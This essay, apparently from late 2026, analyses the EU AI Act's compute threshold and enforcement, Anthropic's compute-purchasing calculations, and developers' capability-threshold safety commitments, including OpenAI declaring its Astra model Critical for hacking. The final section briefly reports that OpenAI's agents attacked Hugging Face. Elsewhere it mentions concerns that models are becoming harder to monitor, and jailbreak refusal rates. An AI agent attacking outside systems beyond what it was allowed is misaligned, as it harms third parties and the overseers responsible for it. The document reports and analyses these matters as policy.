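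The Act's compute threshold is a proxy for capability. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, but nobody can know what a model can do before testing it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that training compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type and is fairly easy to measure, and that a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that governments could also anticipate large runs, because developers needed scarce chips and energy for them and could roughly predict the results from the inputs.

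A fixed number goes out of date in two ways. Negele and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability *t* years after negotiators chose the threshold would be

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{25}}{3^{t}}$$

By December 2026, a developer would need only about 4 × 10^23 operations to match a model that needed 10^25 in December 2023. That is 27 times below the threshold, so the presumption would not apply. Over the same period, the largest training runs would have grown 125-fold, at the fivefold annual rate that Negele and colleagues also report. The threshold therefore misses a growing number of models of the kind it first targeted, while also covering more models that are well behind the frontier.

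The number of models that now exceed the training compute threshold is uncertain because developers often keep their compute figures secret. Tech Jacks Solutions, a weak source, put the number at more than 30 in May 2026, and it is probably higher by now.

Computing done when a model is used further weakens the link between training computing and capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how the same model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. If a user lets a model produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the answer takes about a hundred times as much computing and may be much better, but the amount of computing used to train the model stays the same.

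OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 training-compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. OpenAI did not publish o1-mini's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether it passed the EU's lower threshold.

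Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to run a model that keeps learning after release. The Act's introductory text counts compute used for synthetic data and later fine-tuning. It gives less guidance on another of their examples, in which a developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a successor that stays below the threshold.

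These problems matter more for smaller models that catch up within a year or two than for the very largest models. The largest pass the threshold by a wide margin, but the Commission has to find the smaller ones some other way.

### How the Act can change

Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, so the Commission can amend it by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve. It does not seem to have done so before July 2026, since Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes that month's changes as the first formal amendments to the Act. The Act specifies no measurement that would oblige the Commission to revise the threshold, whereas the Thames planners review ten indicators every five years.

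The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Designation is the best way to cover a model like o1-mini, though the Commission does not appear to have announced any.

The EU has relied more on the code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. The code sets out how providers can meet the Act's general duties, and changing it does not require changing the law. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only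 the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act but have to show compliance in some other way.

All of this depends on officials knowing what developers are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil-society groups warned EU leaders in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

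### New powers and later deadlines

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A few days before these powers began, the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

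The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. By late November, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

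While these powers took effect on time, legislators postponed the high-risk duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
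| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The high-risk duties were in the Commission's first draft, but they will begin more than two years after the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added late.

According to Lewis Silkin, the amendments aim to simplify the law, reduce the burden on companies and address problems in carrying it out. The main practical problem was that the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late. In November 2025, the Commission initially proposed that the high-risk duties start a set time after the standards were ready, and no later than the current dates. Legislators kept only the fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the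 duties may now begin before the standards are ready.

FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split* reports that European data protection authorities called the delay a step backwards and that civil-society groups feared it would weaken protection of people's rights. If an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job in 2027, that person will not have the protections the Act originally promised by then.

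The amendments also came late. Negotiators failed to agree in April and reached a deal on 7 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than necessary, and those that had waited got another 16 months. That gives companies a reason to wait again as the new deadline of December 2027 approaches.

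### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid relying on a threshold that becomes outdated by applying the rules to companies. A law could cover any developer whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount, whether the company made progress through bigger training runs, longer reasoning or a method not yet invented. They cite finance and insurance, where American regulators already supervise firms because risky products change quickly.

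Rules for companies could also cover dangers not tied to a single finished model, such as theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging safety systems. Covering these dangers has become more important now that developers use their best models internally before release. In July 2026 the Commission's AI Office published findings from more than 100 experts, who warned that this practice gives outsiders an incomplete view of the most advanced AI, according to Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports Virkkunen's argument that the Act can keep pace because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

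But spending is a proxy too. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes $1 billion of computing today will take about $37 million in three years. A law that covered only companies spending at least $1 billion would then miss a small firm that developed the same capability. CSET's case for compute thresholds also still has some merit, since training compute is more closely tied to a model's capabilities than a company's total budget is.

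Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that new dangers will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, and that such a law is mainly meant, for now, to help governments learn about those dangers early. This is a persuasive argument for using the law to discover risks, but a less persuasive one for using it to control them once cheaper models have the same abilities.

The Center for Data Innovation prefers a third approach, in which the US government would define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to each risk and update the definition as AI changes. Of the three approaches, this would be the closest to what legislators care about. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so waiting for an agreed test would delay the law too long.

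A law can combine a compute threshold for models with a test of company size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a training-compute threshold for models and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Europe could similarly keep its threshold as a first filter and add a test of company size, so that a large developer could not avoid the strictest duties by training its models more efficiently.

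### The call for a preparedness report

The Act governs companies and the systems they sell, and contains no plan for what Europe should do if AI changes its economy or security within a few years. In a December 2025 study by the research institute RAND Europe and the nonprofit Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues proposed that von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report". They consider it plausible that AI will match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

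They wanted a politically prominent lead author, independent experts and, ideally, delivery within six months. Their model was the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. The new report would cover how Europe could gain economically from AGI while remaining sovereign, prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change, and strengthen international stability. They asked for a report before specific measures because investing too early or failing to secure access to important AI systems could be very expensive.

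Von der Leyen does not appear to have commissioned it. The nearest equivalent came from outside the Commission in September 2026, when former commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the economist Philippe Aghion and others published a *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. It calls for Europe to spend €100 billion on computing and for governments to include AI threats in their crisis plans, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). A co-author presented it in November to the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act.

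The Commission has instead focused on getting companies and public services to use AI. Its envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, delivered a blueprint on 30 November with ten proposals for sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) says that the Commission had planned the blueprint for March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was developing quickly. The blueprint is advisory, and public consultation on it runs until January 2027.

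At a seminar in August, however, a Commission AI expert asked the heads of the commissioners' private offices which of their assumptions might fail if cognitive work became drastically cheaper, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС ще залага на изкуствен интелект, за да ускори икономическия растеж*.

Negele and Juijn also helped write *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026 in which Europe falls behind in AI and loses much of its independence. Members of the European Parliament read it, according to Money.bg's *Europe 2031* (2026). In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike objects that the scenario describes the harm of failing to act on its assumptions but not the harm of acting on them if they are false. Europe might spend billions and become more dependent on American cloud companies while preparing for a future that does not arrive. An independent preparedness report could have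 compared the two harms before officials and investors made up their minds.

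## Buying computing power one to two years ahead of demand

AI developers face similar risks when they order computing power. They may pay for capacity they don't need, or have too little to serve all their customers. A data centre takes one to two years to build, so developers must order capacity long before they know how many people will want their models. In interviews in December 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained how his company makes this decision. Anthropic later had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, so outsiders can compare his reasoning with what happened.

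### Amodei's calculation

At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $8 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025. According to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a report from the event in the newsletter Sources, he did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, a range he called the "cone of uncertainty". If Anthropic bought too little computing power, it would lose customers to competitors, and if it bought too much, it could go bankrupt.

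In February he worked through an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Anthropic started 2026 with annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $10 billion. Two more years of tenfold annual growth would bring that to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To serve that demand, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over five years. The table shows how far revenue would fall short of the annual bill if growth were slower.

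| Growth from the end of 2025 | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly below tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said "no hedge on earth" could save the company even in the $800 billion case. The larger shortfalls overstate the loss for 2028 as a whole, because revenue would keep growing during the year. If fivefold growth continued, Anthropic would take in about $620 billion in revenue in 2028 and lose $380 billion. If tenfold growth resumed after a year's delay, it would take in about $390 billion and lose $610 billion. Even a $380 billion loss would be more than three times what Anthropic raised in November 2026 from the largest share sale on record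 and a simultaneous private sale.

Amodei therefore planned for revenue in the hundreds of billions, not the trillions. He accepted that Anthropic might have to turn some customers away.

### How much to order

Shops have a standard rule for ordering stock before they know the demand, often taught with the example of a newspaper seller who buys the day's papers each morning. Let *c*<sub>u</sub> be the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and *c*<sub>o</sub> the money lost on each unit left over. An extra unit gains *c*<sub>u</sub> if demand *D* exceeds the order *q*, and otherwise loses *c*<sub>o</sub>. It is worth adding units until the two balance on average, which happens when

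$$P(D \le q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

In a simplified model that Amodei gave on the podcast, $50 billion of computing supports $150 billion of revenue, so each dollar of computing that customers use brings in $3. The company misses $2 of profit for each dollar of computing it is short, and loses $1 for each dollar it has in excess. The shortage cost is two-thirds of the two costs combined, so the company should order enough to meet demand in at least two-thirds of cases.

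Suppose that demand could take any of five equally likely levels. The table gives the company's profit in billions of dollars for each order.

| Order | Demand 20 | Demand 50 | Demand 100 | Demand 200 | Demand 400 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| 100 | −40 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 122 |
| 200 | −140 | −50 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 142 |
| 400 | −340 | −250 | −100 | 200 | 800 | 62 |

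An order of $200 billion earns the most on average, as the rule predicts. It meets demand in four cases out of five, compared with three out of five for an order of $100 billion.

The rule assumes the company can survive its losses. If it has $60 billion in reserve, ordering $200 billion would bankrupt it in one case out of five. Suppose bankruptcy would also destroy a future business worth $183 billion, Anthropic's valuation in late 2025 according to Fortune (2025). A one in five chance of losing that costs about $37 billion on average, but the larger order adds only $20 billion to average profit, so the company should order $100 billion instead.

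Amodei's own rule was to buy an amount that Anthropic could be confident of affording "even in the 10th percentile scenario". One way to write this is

$$q \le mD_{10} + R$$

where *m* is the revenue from each dollar of computing that customers use, *D*<sub>10</sub> is a level of demand with only a 10% chance of proving too high, and *R* is the company's reserves. In the example, the limit is 3 × 20 + 60, or $120 billion. A higher *m* raises the limit, which is why Amodei said that his margins determine how much room for error he has. So do larger reserves. Amazon, which planned to spend $200 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, could reasonably order more than Anthropic on exactly the same forecast.

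Real shortages and surpluses differ from the newspaper seller's in ways that change the ratio. Unsold papers are worthless, but a developer can use spare computing power to train better models, so an excess costs less than it seems, though this won't help the developer pay this year's bills. It can also reduce the cost of a shortage by renting extra capacity at the last minute. If it could always rent for $2 what it could have ordered for $1, a shortage would cost it only the extra $1, and the $100 billion order would be the better choice under the rule even without any risk of bankruptcy. But last-minute capacity may be scarce if every developer is short at once, and customers who leave during a shortage may not return.

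### When the capability arrives and when customers pay

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that Amodei's caution was consistent with his belief that AI systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a data center" could exist within one to two years. Patel argued that anyone who expected this should buy as much computing power as possible, because such systems could start their own companies or speed up AI research. He thought Anthropic's purchases made more sense if trillions of dollars of revenue were ten years away.

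Amodei replied that he was fairly sure when the capability would arrive but much less sure when customers would pay for it. He thought that trillions in revenue might follow one or two years after the capability, or possibly as many as five. AI might invent a cure quickly, for example, but people would still have to test it, get it approved, manufacture it and distribute it. On these figures, the capability would arrive between early 2027 and early 2028, but the revenue could arrive between early 2028 and early 2033. A company that signed a five-year contract for computing power starting in 2028 might pay for all of it before the revenue came.

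Amodei's answer is consistent, because under the 10th percentile rule the size of an order depends on demand in a bad year, so a planner can expect enormous growth and still order modestly. Patel's stronger point was that a developer that buys less may fall behind a competitor that buys more. Amodei accepted that extra computing power would bring some gain, but he expected diminishing returns, and a competitor that overspent might go bankrupt first.

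In 2026 revenue followed capability sooner than Amodei had feared, at least for software. Businesses paid heavily for AI that wrote code before AI had become a "country of geniuses". But they can also stop paying while the technology keeps improving. In June, corporate customers were questioning the cost of AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

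A developer's revenue also depends on its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to its own unpopular models and a strong model from OpenAI. Even if Anthropic accurately forecast when AI would become valuable, it would still have to guess whether customers would choose its models or a competitor's.

### Faster growth than Anthropic had planned for

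In late 2025 Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028, according to Fortune. It nearly reached that level two years early, with revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

In its prospectus, Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its supply of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company filled part of the gap with short-term computing, which usually costs more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of this in the third quarter. That was about half of its computing bill for the quarter.

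According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, which the company attributed mainly to short-term computing purchases. Its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, and about $2 billion in charges for matching donations also contributed to that change.

The shortage was partly a choice, because serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing power in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could have served more customers by doing less research, at the risk of having worse models to sell them a year later.

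Anthropic responded by signing much larger contracts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that the company searched so widely that it considered converting old coal plants into data centres. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. The table lists the largest deals in the October prospectus.

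| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's AI chips) | About $161 billion | Five years after each lease starts | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
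| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | In limited cases, including for most of it if Lambda cannot lease a site in time |

By November Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totalled $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Newspapers had earlier reported totals of $518 billion and $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that these figures came from different documents and covered different kinds of spending.

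The SpaceXAI contract gives Anthropic the most freedom if demand falls. But SpaceXAI can also end it on 90 days' notice, and Cape Fear Advisors warns that Anthropic could lose that capacity before replacements arrive.

### Who pays if demand falls short

Anthropic owns little of this equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies borrow money to buy the chips and construct the buildings, and rely on Anthropic's rent to repay it.

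Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two of these arrangements. In one, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion don't have this protection and get paid last. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

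In the other arrangement, developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. They will lease the centres to Fluidstack, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

These guarantees let Anthropic order more than it could finance alone, but they only move the risk to other companies. Broadcom and Google would probably have to pay during a general fall in demand for AI, when their own sales might be falling and used chips would sell for little. Both also bought Anthropic shares in the private sale of November 2026. Some investors already doubted that future returns would justify the sector's spending and debt, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

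### OpenAI's larger plans

Amodei told the December conference that some companies were "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks. He named nobody, but listeners took him to mean OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI announced deals with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for more than 30 gigawatts of computing, while Anthropic reportedly planned at least 10, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks*. (Developers often measure computing by the electricity it uses.)

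Amodei estimated that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. On that estimate, OpenAI's plans would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year once complete, and Anthropic's $100 billion to $150 billion. But OpenAI also had about twice as much revenue, and had expected to end 2025 at an annual rate of more than $20 billion. OpenAI's plans were therefore about 1.5 times as large as Anthropic's relative to revenue, compared with three times as large in gigawatts.

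Some of OpenAI's deals were also less binding than the announcements suggested. In December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said the two companies had not yet completed a definitive agreement for the $100 billion investment announced in September. A company can use a loose deal to hold a place in the queue at little risk, but a binding deal commits it to pay whatever happens. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has postponed its share sale to 2027. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it must pay if demand disappoints.

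### Whether the caution was a mistake

The 2026 shortage is weak evidence about the decision Amodei described in February, which concerned capacity for 2027. Anthropic had ordered much of its mid-2026 capacity 12 to 18 months earlier. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, and few lenders would have financed an order large enough to meet the demand that followed.

Amodei was right to reject the $1 trillion order, and later results support him. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 4.7-fold a year. That is slightly below the fivefold growth he had said would bankrupt the company if it placed the order. At that pace, its annualised revenue at the end of 2027 would be about $465 billion, less than half the computing bill.

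Still, he probably could have ordered somewhat more in 2025. If Anthropic's $55 billion of minimum purchase commitments at the end of that year fell due evenly over five years, it would have owed $11 billion a year, and his low estimate of its 2026 revenue was $20 billion. Leases and other costs would have used up some of that margin. But investors were willing to lend. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's suppliers arranged much of the nearly $50 billion of chip and data-centre debt before Anthropic's revenue surged.

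Ordering too little computing power cost Anthropic some sales and part of its profit margin, but the company still had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could correct the mistake by signing new contracts. A company that had ordered far too much might not have survived.

The new contracts leave less room for error. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030, while its obligations and other running costs would come to about $548 billion. Its cash and the money from its share sales would cover $239 billion of the $260 billion gap, and it could probably borrow the rest.

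If revenue fell by a quarter, the gap would grow by another $72 billion, and about $449 billion of obligations would still fall due after 2030. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering them discounts if they commit to a fixed minimum spend over several years. In June 2026 its contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue.

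## AI developers' safety commitments tied to capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have tried to plan safety measures without guessing when models will reach particular capabilities. They promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, known as a capability threshold, they will have stated safeguards in place before releasing it or, at the most dangerous levels, before developing it further. Specialists call this an if-then commitment.

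Anthropic and OpenAI have since had models that reached a capability threshold or came so close that the company couldn't tell, and they usually acted before they were certain. They have found it harder to keep their promised responses fixed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and an OpenAI model reached the highest level for hacking ability in the company's framework before the framework specified safeguards for that level.

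### How the commitments work

Developers can make if-then commitments without forecasting when a capability will arrive. Someone who expects AI to help beginners make biological weapons by 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 can agree today on which safeguards a developer should adopt when it happens. If the capability never appears, the developer never has to pay for those safeguards.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and matched each level of ability with a set of protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic wanted the policy to be "iterative"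 and "exportable", meaning that it expected to revise the rules and hoped other developers would copy them. Others did, and GovAI says the resulting frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the "Critical" threshold creates an unprecedented route. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

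| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
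| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model; for the first two categories, also add safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one, because someone with better tools or instructions may get more out of the same model. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a lower bound, and a developer that waited for proof would tend to act too late. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, *c* is the cost of the safeguards, and *H* is the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth adding when

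$$p > \frac{c}{H}$$

If the harm a safeguard would prevent is 20 times the safeguard's cost, a 5% chance of that harm is enough to justify it. This supports acting when a developer can no longer rule a capability out, as both companies have done.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It tightened security against theft of the model and added filters to block help with such weapons.

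The trigger worked well, but Anthropic had just made the required response easier. A new edition of the policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, and its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that hold the model. The change may have been justified, since protecting against such people is difficult and expensive, but a standard that a company can revise days before having to meet it does not bind the company tightly.

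Anthropic (2026) announced a much larger revision on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also commits to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. But it no longer promises to pause when its safeguards are inadequate, unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

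Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It had also found the thresholds more ambiguous than it expected, because models spent a long time in a range where nobody could show whether they were dangerous or safe. And it doubted that any single company could meet the requirements for the highest levels, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined government.

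Critics reply that the old pledge mattered most when competition was strong. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause without losing much, so a promise to pause only in that case adds little to what it might have done anyway. Critics also worry about losing a clear point at which the company must decide. When a model crosses a threshold, employees and journalists can ask whether the company has stopped. A series of risk reports might instead describe a steadily growing danger without any one of them requiring the company to act.

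The earlier pledge was weaker than many people thought, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Its argument about competition also has some merit, since a pause could have lasted for years if Anthropic had been waiting for safeguards against a hostile government. But the argument depends on how competitors and governments would have reacted. A pause by a leading developer might have persuaded some of them to act, and Anthropic gave up the chance to learn whether it would.

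The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0, compared with three in the 20 months after the first version. A policy for fast-changing technology should change, and frequent revision does not necessarily weaken it. But anyone checking whether Anthropic has kept a promise must first find out which version was in force.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

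After its models' hacking skills improved rapidly during 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, without definitive proof that the model met the threshold.

Less than seven months later, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that a model might have reached the next threshold, Critical. The company said it had concluded "last night", after tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It tightened security around Astra, extended monitoring to all uses in which the model acted as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

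On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold. The model scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, so the test could no longer measure how good it was. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI had to use judgement to reach this conclusion, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and gives no number. The border with High is also unclear. In its earlier post, OpenAI had described High as the ability to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The remaining differences between High and the stricter category are how many systems the model can attack, how important they are and how much help it needs. OpenAI chose the stricter category, although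 it could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many".

Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to follow within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

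The table compares these events with what OpenAI had written in April 2025.

| The framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and monitoring before it had finished assessing Astra |
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused some work on Astra and continued work that met its new controls |
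| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still planning an update on 18 August, and used the existing version on 1 September |
| Release a model only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judged that they did on 1 September and began the release on 3 September |

OpenAI can argue that it complied. On 7 August it knew only that Critical capability was possible. The halt applies until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and it did so over the following weeks. OpenAI had expected to make the update but had not strictly promised it.

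As that defence shows, the framework specified what should happen if OpenAI had no safeguards for Critical, but not what those safeguards should be. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard while approval of a valuable model was pending. It had nearly 16 months between publishing the framework and the warning of 7 August, then 25 days before it declared the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient. High and Critical were seven months apart, so if a protection took longer than that to build, work on it would have had to start before the High threshold was reached, as with flood defences that take decades.

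The framework also gives no number for "sufficiently minimize", such as a maximum failure rate for the whole system. In OpenAI's tests of tricks meant to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would still work 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including automatic filters and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

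In 2025, AI Lab Watch wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the second version of the framework was clearer than the first but "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that safeguards worked.

### Pauses prompted by incidents

OpenAI's longest pauses in 2026 followed security incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

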